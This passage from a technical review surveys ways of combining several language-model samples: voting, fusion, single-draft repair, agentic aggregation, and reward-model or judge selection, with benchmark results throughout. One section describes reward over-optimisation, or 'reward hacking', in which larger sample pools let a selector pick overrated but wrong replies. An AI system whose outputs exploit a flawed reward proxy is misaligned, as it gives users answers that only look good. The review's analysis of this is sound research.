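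Reasoning models show a similar loss of variety. Karouzos and colleagues found that the average cosine distance between samples fell from 0.32 for the base Olmo 3 model to 0.12 for the reasoning version and 0.11 for the ordinary chat version. The reasoning version lost most of its variety when it was trained on reasoning traces written by only two other models. Preventing it from reasoning before it replied lowered its accuracy on hard tasks but didn't restore the variety.

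On GSM8K, voting over 16 samples added 24 points for the base model and only 0.4 for the reasoning model. But the reasoning model was already right 93% of the time, so it had little room to improve. Two other versions make a fairer comparison because both scored about 49% on algebra problems. Voting added 15 points for the one whose correct solutions were twice as varied, and 7 for the other. This supports the claim that voting needs varied samples.

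In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 100 open-ended prompts to 25 models, including some of the largest then available, and drew 50 replies to each prompt from each model. For 79% of the combinations of model and prompt, the average similarity among the replies exceeded 0.8. Some of this similarity comes from answering the same prompt, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs of replies in this kind of data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

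In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) found the same tendency in recent models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. They compared two stories at a time to see which had a narrative more similar to a reference story's. When one of the larger models wrote the reference, a second story by the same model usually won 80% to 90% of its comparisons, compared with 31% for another person's story when a person wrote the reference. Raising the temperature or telling the models what to avoid made little difference. These studies of larger models measure how varied the replies are, not whether voting improves chat.

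### When the most typical reply is not the best

Voting relies on good answers agreeing. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) argues that on creative tasks, a model may give replies with different meanings because there are several good answers. The most common answer may be the least interesting. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 replies compared it to a river. Voting would select the river metaphor, which is little use to someone who wants an original image.

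Models favour typical ideas even before any vote. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, compared five models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with people on tasks such as finding new uses for everyday objects. At a temperature of 1.0, 50% of the human ideas had a close match among the models' ideas, while 89% had one in an equally large sample from other people. The models missed unusual ideas most often. At a temperature of 0.3, the models matched only 21% of the human ideas, but fewer of their replies fell outside the human range (3%, compared with 8% at 1.0).

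Agreement can mislead on factual questions too. Universal self-consistency improved the older models' answers on TruthfulQA, but Karouzos and colleagues found that voting made every Olmo 3 model less accurate on it. They attribute the drop to the models converging on the misconceptions the questions were designed to test.

Whether voting helps on chat can depend on how agreement is measured. Wu and colleagues drew 30 replies per prompt from five Llama chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They compared several ways of choosing one reply, using length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The baseline was a single reply generated by always taking the most probable token.

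| How the system chooses a sample | Average change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|
| A judge model scores it against each of the others | +3.6 |
| A judge model scores it alone | +1.7 |
| Word overlap with the others | +1.3 |
| Embedding similarity to the others | −1.4 |
| Length, taking the longest | −3.5 |

Embedding similarity, which Ahmed and Elafifi's method uses, made the results worse. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because embedding models miss small differences between replies with similar meanings. Ahmed and Elafifi also tried two selectors that don't use embeddings, but universal self-consistency gained little and picking the longest reply gained nothing. They didn't have a separate judge model compare the samples, which worked best for Wu and colleagues, so a weak selector could still partly explain why their gain was small. The judge method gained more than three points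 even for the two 70-billion-parameter models, although all the samples came from a low temperature of 0.3, which normally makes them more alike. Its largest gains were on writing prompts. Some of the gain comes from the judge's own assessment of quality, since the judge helped even without the other samples.

These results also give some sense of what 0.30 judge points might be worth. On MT-Bench, where a judge grades replies from 1 to 10, the method that raised win rate by 3.6 points raised the average grade by 0.28. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with the 13-billion-parameter version raised it by only 0.18. The prompts and judges differ from Ahmed and Elafifi's, but a gain that looks tiny on a ten-point scale may still be useful.

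### Averaging several lines of reasoning

With a reasoning model, a system can combine the reasoning before the model writes its reply. Wang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Think in Parallel, Answer as One*, introduced a method called ThinkMerge that does this. The model first writes K separate reasoning traces. For each token of the reply, it then calculates a score for every possible next token after each trace. These scores are called logits, and the system averages them before turning them into probabilities:

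P(next token) = softmax((1/K) · Σₖ zₖ)

Here zₖ is the list of logits given trace k, and softmax converts the averaged logits into probabilities. The system picks a token, adds that same token to the reply after each trace, and repeats. If a token is almost impossible given one trace, its combined probability is usually low even when it is likely given the others. ThinkMerge therefore also favours what the traces have in common, but it produces a single reply without comparing finished texts.

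Wang, Du and colleagues tested merging traces on mathematics, science questions, code and web research, but not on chat graded by preference. On LiveCodeBench, merging two traces raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 57.1% to 59.6%, while merging eight lowered it to 53.2%. The largest reasoning model in that test, with 30 billion parameters, scored lower with two, four or eight merged traces than with one, except when the system merged only the shortest two of 64.

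On a web research benchmark, merging eight traces raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter agent from 50.4% to 57.6%. The same method lowered the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter agent from 26.4% to 5.4%, probably because most of the smaller agent's traces were poor and the few good ones had little effect on the average.

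## Writing one new answer from several

Voting favours whatever the samples have in common, while synthesis can also keep a good point that appears in only one of them. The same synthesis procedure works for both mathematics and chat.

### Instructions for combining samples

Khairi and colleagues call their procedure Fusion-of-N and the model that writes the combined reply the fusor. The fusor receives the user's prompt and the samples in random order. It first notes how the samples differ in content, language quality and responsibility. It then writes a reply that combines their strengths, avoids their weaknesses and concentrates on the most relevant and accurate information. In early tests, Khairi and colleagues found it important to tell the fusor to discard the worst parts as well as keep the best. They give the fusor the same instructions for every task and language.

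*HeavySkill* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that suits problems with a right answer. The model summarises the reasoning in each sample, analyses where the samples differ and decides which reasoning is correct. The prompt includes a warning that the correct answer may appear in very few samples or in none. If the model concludes that every sample is wrong, it may solve the problem again.

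A fusor mostly copies from the samples it is given. Khairi and colleagues compared fused replies with the samples, using 50 prompts each in Arabic, English and Chinese. When Command A, a model with 111 billion parameters, fused five of its own samples, 88% to 94% of the text matched one of them. When it fused samples from the much smaller Aya Expanse 8B, 84% to 92% matched, so Command A wasn't simply ignoring the weaker replies and writing its own. Short chance matches inflate all of these figures.

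A fused answer can be long. For one prompt in their data, about whether audience interaction can improve a comedian's delivery and stage presence, the fused reply has six headings and 17 list items covering benefits, types of interaction, pitfalls and famous examples. Merging the distinct points of several replies easily produces an answer like this, and a judge may prefer it for its completeness, its length or its formatting.

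### Answers better than every sample

The quality of most open-ended answers is a matter of degree, so a new answer will sometimes beat all the samples by luck. *KARL* (2026), a report on training agents that search for information, combined five attempts per question on a benchmark called PMBench. The synthesised answer was better than all five attempts 23.7% of the time. If there were no ties, a sixth ordinary attempt would beat the other five one time in six, or 16.7%, so synthesis improved on chance by only 7 percentage points.

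Translation provides stronger evidence. Khairi and colleagues scored translations with XComet-XL, a model that compares them with a reference translation. They used the same scores to pick the best of five samples for each text, which a real system couldn't do without the reference. The fused translations still scored higher on average than these best samples in German, Russian and Chinese, but not in the other seven languages.

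Fusing can also produce more accurate answers than the fusor gives on its own. On GeoFactX, a set of factual questions about geography, Khairi and colleagues had Command A fuse one sample from each of five models, including itself. The fused answers were right 58.6% of the time, compared with 40.5% for Command A's own samples, 48.9% for the best model's samples, and 49.8% for samples selected by a reward model. Different models probably answered different questions correctly, and the fusor could often identify the correct answer.

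Wang, Guo and colleagues have evidence that synthesis can solve a problem when every sample is wrong. On IMO-AnswerBench, a set of competition problems, at least one sample from the reasoning model Kimi K2 Thinking was right on 85.3% of problems. When the model wrote four combined answers per problem, at least one was right on 88.0%. So it must have solved at least 2.7% of the problems from samples that were all wrong. It may have solved some of these by starting again, which the prompt allows.

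A model combining several attempts has more trouble adopting a correct one when few are correct. Wang, Guo and colleagues had a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model attempt each problem 16 times and then combine the attempts. When more than half of the attempts were right, the combined answer was right over 98% of the time. When fewer than half were right, the combined answer was right on just over 500 problems and wrong on about 1,400. A majority vote would have failed on many of the problems that the model got right by combining attempts.

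### One aggregator on mathematics, code, constraints and chat

Wang, Guo and colleagues also ran their procedure on all the main kinds of benchmark, so the results can be compared within a single study. Each model wrote 8 or 16 samples per prompt and then four combined answers. The table shows the average score of the combined answers minus the average score of the single samples, in points. The mathematics results use problems from the February 2025 HMMT competition, with eight samples per problem.

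| Reasoning model | Mathematics (HMMT) | Code (LiveCodeBench) | Constraints (IFEval) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +8.8 | +1.3 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B | +6.7 | +0.5 | +33.6 | −2.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +5.0 | −0.5 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| GLM 4.6 | +8.7 | +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | +5.8 | +2.5 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

The average gain was 7.0 points on mathematics and 0.8 on code, while Arena-Hard scores fell by an average of 0.8. The aggregator could only read the programs, not run them, as with best-of-N in Meng and Zhang's coding experiment.

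Wang, Guo and colleagues write that GPT-OSS-20B improved from 69.7% to 85.5% on LiveCodeBench, but according to their table, 85.5% is the share of problems on which at least one of the four combined programs was right. The average combined program was right 69.2% of the time, slightly less often than a single sample. The gap between 69.2% and 85.5% means the combined programs still differed a lot, so running good tests on several of them could have raised accuracy substantially.

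The same applies to IFEval. For every model except R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B, the combined replies passed 85% to 92% of the time on average, but at least one of the four passed 92% to 98% of the time. A system that could count the words or bullet points in its own replies could pick that one. R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B's single samples scored only 35.7%, compared with 85.4% for Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size. Some widespread fault probably spoiled its first replies, and the second pass repaired much of it.

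All five Arena-Hard scores fell, four of them by no more than one point, which is about how much a judge's score can change when it grades the same replies again. But if gains and losses were equally likely, all five changes would go in the same direction only one time in 16. Wang, Guo and colleagues suggest that an average of several replies may lack the stylistic details a judge favours, but they don't test this. They also don't state which version of Arena-Hard or which judge they used, or whether the scores adjust for style.

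### Larger gains on chat than on code

Li and colleagues found the opposite pattern with two older models that don't reason at length before replying. Their method, Generative Self-Aggregation, draws three samples and has the same model write a fourth answer from them. Except for the single reply, the alternatives in the table use similar amounts of computation. Self-Refine has the model criticise and revise one draft.

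| Model and benchmark | Single reply | Model picks one of three | Self-Refine | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, code (MBPP) | 73.2% | 72.6% | 70.6% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, chat (AlpacaEval) | 48.0% | 50.2% | 51.6% | 55.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, code (MBPP) | 55.2% | 53.2% | 52.8% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, chat (AlpacaEval) | 27.6% | 29.1% | 24.4% | 29.3% |

For GPT-4o mini, synthesis added one point on code (MBPP) and 7.9 points on chat (AlpacaEval). One point on MBPP is at most ten problems. The AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge, so the chat gain doesn't come merely from longer answers. On MT-Bench, synthesis raised GPT-4o mini's average grade from 8.95 to 9.13 out of 10.

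Code had less room for improvement than chat. At least one of GPT-4o mini's samples was right on 78.6% of MBPP problems, so perfect selection would have added only 5.4 points. On AlpacaEval, keeping the judge's favorite sample would have added 13.7 points, although some of that gain would come from inconsistent verdicts. Synthesis added more than half as much. For Llama 3 8B, synthesis on chat was barely better than having the model pick a sample, perhaps because weaker models are also worse at editing.

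Khairi and colleagues provide the most extensive evidence that synthesis can help on chat. They tested 498 prompts from the second version of Arena-Hard in English and ten other languages. Command A and Aya Expanse 8B each wrote five samples per prompt, and Command A fused both sets. GPT-4o judged the replies against those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared fusion with best-of-five selection by a strong reward model.

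Fusing Command A's samples gave a higher win rate than best-of-five in 9 of the 11 languages. The difference averaged 3.8 points in fusion's favor and ranged from a 9.6-point gain in English to a 3.5-point loss in Chinese. In German and Spanish, fusion raised Command A's win rate against Gemini above 50%. For Aya, fusion beat best-of-five in all 11 languages, by an average of 8.0 points.

Most of the improvement came from the first few samples. In tests on four languages, fusing two samples raised the win rate by about six points, while best-of-N needed about four samples for a similar gain. Neither method improved much beyond seven samples. The large gain from only two samples suggests that the fusor's editing may matter as much as the variety in the pool. Li and colleagues' results for GPT-4o mini also suggest this, because Self-Refine produced 3.6 of the 7.9 points on AlpacaEval from a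 single draft. But Self-Refine made Llama 3 8B worse, so extra editing doesn't reliably help.

Fusion had no such advantage on school mathematics. On MGSM, which has 250 problems per language, best-of-five was more accurate than fusion in six of the seven languages tested, by 0.4 to 2.8 points. The reward model's selections were already close to the best possible. In English, for example, best-of-five scored 98.0%, fusion scored 97.6%, and perfect selection would have scored 98.8%.

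### The model that writes and the samples it reads

The fusor's size matters a lot. Khairi and colleagues compared three Gemma 3 models, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, with Command A as fusors. Replacing the 27-billion-parameter model with Command A raised the average win rate by 5.5 points. The smaller models were more useful for scoring samples in best-of-N than for fusing them, but at the largest size fusion worked better. Command A comes from a different model family, so its size may not explain the whole difference.

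In mathematics, an aggregator can be useful without being a strong solver. Wang, Guo and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct samples from a reasoning model that is better at competition problems. Qwen's combined answers were more accurate than the average sample it received. Training can also help small aggregators, as Zhao and colleagues found with AggLM and Aggarwal and colleagues found with ParaGator.

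Khairi and colleagues used 1,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, in ten languages, to test the effect of the pool. The scores are win rates against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Pool of samples | Best-of-N | Fusion | Advantage of fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One from each of five models | 61.0% | 65.4% | 4.4 points |
| The same, with a weaker Gemma model | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 points |
| One from each of four models, without Kimi K2 | 60.2% | 62.9% | 2.7 points |
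| Five from DeepSeek-V3 | 58.9% | 59.0% | 0.1 points |

A single sample from Command A scored 57.9%, so fusing five samples from one model was hardly better than taking one sample from another. But fusing samples from five models gained 7.5 points. The mixed pool may contain more distinct ideas to combine and some better individual replies.

Researchers have disagreed about whether to combine answers from different models. Mixture-of-Agents (2024) arranges several models in layers, and each layer rewrites the answers from the one before. The Self-MoA paper (2025) argued that weak models' answers can make the result worse, and proposed drawing all the samples from one strong model. Archon (2024) searches for a good sequence of steps such as sampling, ranking and fusing. Aggregation fine-tuning (2025) trains a model on examples of several drafts followed by a better answer.

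The UltraFeedback results, which seem to contradict Self-MoA, are not quite a fair test of it. Self-MoA calls for a strong model, and Khairi and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3 as weaker than Command A on this benchmark. A pool from one model can work in other conditions, since Command A beat best-of-five on Arena-Hard prompts by fusing only its own samples.

### Repairing one draft

If much of the benefit comes from editing, a system may not need several complete samples. *Verifier—Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UCoE, which makes at most one repair to one draft. A separate 35-billion-parameter model scores the draft on several criteria, and a small program combines the scores. The scoring model then describes the draft's problem on its weakest criterion, and the original model fixes that problem without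 changing the rest. The system returns the repaired version only if it scores more than 0.01 higher than the draft.

To choose a scoring program, UCoE copies replies and damages one property of each copy. It may delete the two most informative sentences, insert an unsupported claim or add irrelevant material. A good program should score the original above the damaged copy. UCoE picks the program with the highest accuracy on the type of damage it detects worst, because a program with a high average could still be very poor at detecting one type. It also tests new programs as it works through the tasks, and saves short notes on successful repairs for later prompts.

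Xu and colleagues express the value of choosing between two replies with a formula. Let q be the share of pairs in which exactly one reply is adequate, and let p be the chance that the selector picks the adequate one. Compared with choosing at random, the selector raises the share of adequate replies by

gain = q · (p − ½)

With q = 0.3 and p = 0.8, the gain is nine percentage points.

In the main comparison, a judge chose between UCoE's reply and the same model's ordinary reply, so a score of 50% means no difference. UCoE scored above 50% on all six open-ended benchmarks with both models, averaging 59.0% for Qwen3-8B and 57.2% for Qwen3.8-27B. On Arena-Hard's style-adjusted score, Qwen3-8B rose from 7.0 to 10.2 and Qwen3.8-27B from 51.6 to 60.9. The 27B model's gain is more than twice the roughly four-point threshold for a fixed judge.

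The gains on checkable tasks were modest. Qwen3-8B improved from 30.0% to 34.7% on IFBench, which is seven more prompts out of 150, and from 56.5% to 59.2% on competition mathematics. Its accuracy on BigCodeBench-Hard stayed at 21.6%. UCoE didn't run the programs, which may make them hard to repair, just as it's hard to select programs by reading them.

Other kinds of feedback did much worse with the same single revision. Qwen3-8B's average preference score was 48.0% when the system relied on a judge's overall verdict and critique, and three other methods scored between 45.0% and 48.7%. An extra draft alone therefore doesn't explain UCoE's gains. Removing the repair step and keeping only the saved notes lowered UCoE's Arena-Hard preference score from 58.3% to 50.8%.

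UCoE also left most replies unchanged in one analysis. Its updated scoring program accepted 94 of 360 proposed repairs on Arena-Hard. An outside judge preferred the repaired reply in 73 of these 94 cases and the draft in seven, with 14 ties. If the other 266 prompts count as ties, the preference score is 59.2%, close to the main result. Synthesis usually replaces every reply, including good ones, so it has more chances to introduce mistakes.

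UCoE shows that a second pass can fix faults in chat replies, and that the judge scores the improved replies higher. The improvement came partly from outside the two models that wrote the drafts, because a model larger than either of them scored the drafts. UCoE doesn't test whether several samples contain complementary material.

### Long answers built from several investigations

Merging has the clearest advantage on research tasks. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, had agents investigate each question eight times with web search. The record of one investigation can run to hundreds of steps, so eight records can be too long to give an aggregator at once. Their method, AggAgent, gives a model tools to read the final answers, search for keywords in any record and open particular steps. The model can check where the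 answers disagree before it writes its own.

The table averages results over three models. BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA are search tasks with reference answers. HealthBench-Hard and ResearchRubrics require long replies, which a judge model grades against a list of specific criteria. "Most confident" returns the answer that the agent gave the highest confidence. "Answers only" has a model write a new answer from the eight final answers, without access to the records.

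| Benchmark | Single attempt | Most confident | Answers only | AggAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 39.3 | 60.2 | 61.8 | 63.3 |
| DeepSearchQA | 45.4 | 52.2 | 56.9 | 60.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | 10.4 | 10.6 | 21.3 | 26.8 |
| ResearchRubrics | 39.3 | 39.7 | 41.0 | 46.7 |

On BrowseComp, using the agents' confidence to select an answer produced most of the available gain. Confidence was almost useless on the two tasks with long replies. Lee and colleagues report that it was also poorly calibrated on DeepSearchQA, where answers are checkable, but a question can have several correct items and the agent must find all of them.

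AggAgent gained 16.4 points on HealthBench-Hard and 7.4 on ResearchRubrics, so eight long replies to the same question can differ in useful ways. Lee and colleagues also tried a version that read the same records but had to return one of the existing answers. This version was often competitive on search tasks but much worse on research reports. Lee and colleagues suggest that a search attempt is usually right or wrong as a whole, while the good parts of a report are spread over several attempts. In the earlier calculation, a perfect editor beats a perfect selector when the good parts are spread out in this way.

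The grading may favour merged reports too. If the criteria list facts a reply should contain, a report with more material can meet more of them. Some criteria subtract points, which discourages copying everything, but Lee and colleagues don't adjust the scores for length. Their result therefore doesn't imply that a judge comparing two reports would prefer the merged one by a similar margin.

### Length, prompts and baselines

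The chat results range from small losses to gains of more than nine points. In this table, each pool of samples and each draft comes from a single model.

| Study and model | Help from a larger model | Adjustment | Change in score on judged chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, GPT-4o mini | No | Length | +7.9 |
| Li and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | No | Length | +1.8 |
| Khairi and colleagues, Command A | No | None reported | +3.8 over best-of-five |
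| Khairi and colleagues, Aya Expanse 8B | Yes, as fusor | None reported | +8.0 over best-of-five |
| Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Yes, for feedback | Length and formatting | +3.2 |
| Xu and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B | Yes, for feedback | Length and formatting | +9.3 |
| Wang, Guo and colleagues, five reasoning models | No | Not stated | −2.1 to −0.1 |

Two of the largest gains remain after adjusting for length, so longer replies can't explain all of the gains. They may explain part of Khairi and colleagues' results, since the setup encouraged the fusor to include more points and the judge was given the full text. Mixed pools can't explain any of the gains in the table, although they produced the best results on UltraFeedback.

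Aya gained twice as much as Command A with the same fusor, probably in part because the fusor is stronger than Aya. But GPT-4o mini gained almost as much as Aya by combining its own samples, so the size of the writer or adviser can't fully explain why some studies found gains and Wang, Guo and colleagues didn't.

Their models also differ in being reasoning models, which can compare several approaches and revise their plans before replying, so an aggregator may have less left to improve. But the same models gained an average of seven points on mathematics, which weakens this explanation. Their prompt may also matter, since choosing the correct line of reasoning is only part of writing a good chat reply. Giving the same samples to a fusor with Khairi and colleagues' instructions would help separate these explanations.

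The choice of baseline can reverse a comparison between fusion and best-of-N. In Chinese, Command A's win rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro was 3.5 points lower with fusion than with best-of-five. But when GPT-4o compared the replies directly, it preferred the fused reply 55% of the time and the best-of-five reply 38%. Khairi and colleagues also trained two copies of a 111-billion-parameter model, one on fused replies and one on best-of-N replies. The copy trained on fused replies scored 2.5 points higher against Gemini 2.5 Flash but lost the direct comparison, 49% to 51% on average. A difference of a few points against one baseline is weak evidence about which method's replies the judge would prefer side by side.

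## Reward models and judges as selectors

In best-of-N, a learned scorer has to find the best of several replies to the same prompt. This is harder than ranking models or telling good replies from bad ones across a dataset, because samples from one model often share the same strengths and mistakes.

### Scores that follow the prompt

Suppose a judge scores three replies to each of three prompts, and the true quality of every reply is known. The numbers are invented.

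| Prompt | True quality of replies A, B and C | Judge's scores for A, B and C | Judge's pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-largest number in a list | 9, 8, 7 | 8, 9, 8 | B |
| "Should I buy a horse?" | 6, 5, 4 | 5, 6, 5 | B |
| A sonnet without the letter "e" | 3, 2, 1 | 2, 3, 2 | B |

Across all nine replies, the scores correlate with quality at 0.93, because they are high for the easy prompt and low for the hard one. Within each prompt, the correlation is zero. The judge's picks average 5 in quality, the same as a random choice, while the best replies average 6.

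The judge that Landesberg studied is a milder case of this, with correlations of 0.47 overall and 0.27 within prompts. The experiment used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four replies each. Three replies came from Llama 3.3 70B, one of them with a different system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), and the fourth came from a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. GPT-5 scored each reply from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores that came with the data. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores, so agreement about which prompts had the better replies raised the overall correlation.

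Landesberg measures a selector by its recovery, the share of the possible gain that it captures:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best replies − quality of random picks)

As noted earlier, GPT-5's recovery was 21%. It picked the best of the four replies 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

Ties caused some of the loss. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two replies to the same prompt tied 67% of the time, and the top score was almost never unique. If four replies have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives them all the same score, the system picks at random, for an average quality of 0.74. But on 500 prompts, averaging five scores per reply cut ties for first place from 99% to 29% and raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

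Asking the judge to compare replies directly gave mixed results. With two replies per prompt, direct comparison raised recovery from 21% to 61%, although a few pairs included a deliberately bad reply that was easy to reject. With four replies per prompt, comparing every pair worked worse than scoring each reply separately. Recovery fell from 26% to 12% for GPT-4.1 mini on 100 prompts, and from 80% to 69% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. Both GPT-5 figures are far above the 21% in the main experiment, so recovery evidently varies a lot between test sets.

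It also varies between judges. Landesberg tested five on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation overstated how well every judge selects answers. Still, the best judge captured more than two thirds of the possible gain, so selection on chat need not be weak. The exact percentages are less certain because the reference scores are only a proxy for quality.

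A judge's scores also depend on which replies are in the pool. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad reply to each pool in the main experiment, GPT-5's overall correlation rose to 0.82 and its recovery to 67%. The scores rose because GPT-5 avoided an obvious failure, not because it had become better at distinguishing the good replies. Samples from a competent model rarely contain such a failure.

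The setup closest to ordinary best-of-N was a small pilot that drew four samples per prompt from one model. GPT-4.1 mini's scores correlated with GPT-5.2's at 0.70 overall, but its recovery was only 2.2%. The pilot used just 24 prompts, so the true recovery could be quite different.

### Choosing correct answers and choosing preferred ones

If learned scorers were much better at recognising correct answers than good advice, this could explain why best-of-N helps more on mathematics. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark from 2024, tests both abilities. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), one half of PPE has 16,000 pairs of Chatbot Arena replies with human preferences, and the other has replies to hard benchmark questions with known answers. Developers still use both halves. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), for example, uses them along with JudgeBench, whose labels depend on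 factual and logical correctness.

Landesberg repeated the selection test on 512 mathematics problems from PPE, with 32 solutions each. The judge did only slightly better than on chat. Its correlation with correctness within problems was 0.30, compared with 0.27 for quality on chat, and its recovery was 30%, compared with 21%. The share of variance that came from differences among answers to the same prompt changed more, from 19% of the variance in quality on chat to 70% of the variance in correctness on mathematics.

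The formula for best-of-N multiplies the selector's correlation by the within-prompt spread, so an equally weak selector can gain more on mathematics than on chat because the solutions differ more. The comparison is rough, since a solution is either right or wrong while chat scores vary by degree. Still, it suggests that a weak selector alone can't explain the difference between mathematics and chat, unless the mathematics system can run a check that the chat system can't.

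In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested over 100 reward models and judges on 1,865 prompts. In most categories, the scorer must pick the one good reply out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table gives the accuracy of one reward model and two general models acting as judges.

| Category | What the good reply does | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
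|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions | Meets a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3% | 61.9% | 41.9% |
| Mathematics | Reaches the correct answer | 77.6% | 89.8% | 74.9% |
| Factuality | Avoids factual errors | 84.6% | 75.5% | 82.7% |
| Focus | Answers the question that the user asked | 98.4% | 80.5% | 86.2% |

All three did worst on precise instructions, where a short program could pick the right reply every time.

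Malik and colleagues made the bad replies in the focus test by slightly changing the user's prompt, so those replies answer the wrong question. Two sensible replies about buying a horse would be much harder to separate, so the high focus scores don't show that reward models can choose between good pieces of advice. In another of Landesberg's tests, a judge recovered 87% of the possible gain on 300 prompts from RewardBench 2, far more than GPT-5 did in the main chat experiment.

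RewardBench 2 scores are still useful for comparing selectors. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick from 16 replies by an eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on seven benchmarks. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of its picks. But only one of the seven benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2, lacks checkable answers, so this result is weaker evidence about chat.

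The study used a fairly weak model to write the replies because stronger ones got so many of their 16 answers right that the choice of selector made less difference. Published gains from best-of-N may therefore shrink as models improve, at least on benchmarks where they already get nearly everything right.

People also want different things from a reply, which a single score can't capture. Someone who asks for a blunt answer may get a poor result from a selector that has learned to score long, balanced replies higher. *RMGAP* (2026) tests 24 model configurations on prompts that express a particular preference. Its best-of-N accuracy counts a prompt as correct only if the scorer ranks the matching reply above every alternative.

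### More samples, more overrated replies

A larger pool is more likely to contain a poor reply that the reward model or judge scores far too highly, so extra samples can eventually make the selected reply worse, as in Yano and colleagues' analysis. This is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it in an artificial setting. They treated a reward model with six billion parameters as the true standard of quality, since collecting enough human verdicts would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts and used these as selectors. As N grew, the selected replies' true score rose at first and then fell. It followed the formula

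true gain = d(α − βd), where d² = ln N − (N−1)/N

Here d measures how far selection moves the replies away from the model's usual output, and α and β are constants that depend on the selector. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Because d grows slowly with N, the gain falls slowly as more samples are added. If the best N were 8, the gain would return to zero at about 335 samples by this formula. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to results with up to 1,000 samples, then used it to predict the results of an experiment with up to 60,000.

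Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Normally distributed random error, as in Gui and colleagues' model, can't cause the fall, so the reward model's errors must follow some other pattern, such as giving high scores to a kind of reply it rarely saw in training.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found the same rise and fall using up to 512 samples from a three-billion-parameter Llama model. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and dropped to 71.5% at 512 samples. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of hard reasoning tasks, it dropped from 17.3% to 1.7%.

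In one problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The task is to find the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts. The correct answer is 100 pounds, but one long reply halved David's amount instead of Sarah's and got 50. The reward model ranked this reply near the top of 1,000, perhaps because its neat numbered steps looked like good reasoning.

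Over-optimisation probably isn't the main reason for small gains on chat, where most of the experiments used between 3 and 16 samples. A selector that ranks answers to the same prompt poorly can limit the gain at any N. But over-optimisation can start at a small N on hard prompts. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) used best-of-N to write film reviews with a given sentiment, and the system returned more than twice as many unacceptable replies at N = 32 as at N = 1.

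### Making the selector more careful

Rho and Lee attribute part of the problem to training data that records only which of two replies is better. A reward model trained on such data can find the least bad reply without detecting that all the replies are bad. Rho and Lee therefore let annotators reject every reply, and train the model so that a score above zero means a reply is better than no reply. The system then generates replies in small batches and stops when one scores above a threshold. If none does, it can pass the question to a person. With a strict threshold, this cut the number of unacceptable replies by 70%.

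Yu and colleagues lower the scores of unusual replies. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical replies. The network predicts less accurately on unfamiliar replies, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the reward model's score. On GSM8K, accuracy with 512 samples rose from 71.5% to 81.1%. On BIG-Bench Hard it rose from 1.7% to 11.0%, but ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar reply reached 22.1%.

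Some of this improvement may come from formatting. The laundry reply also failed to give its answer in the required form, and a penalty for unfamiliar replies favours replies that use that form. Best-of-N never exceeded 11.5% on MATH-500 in this study, while Bay and Yearick measured about 27% for single attempts by a smaller model from the same family. A strict answer format could explain the low scores.

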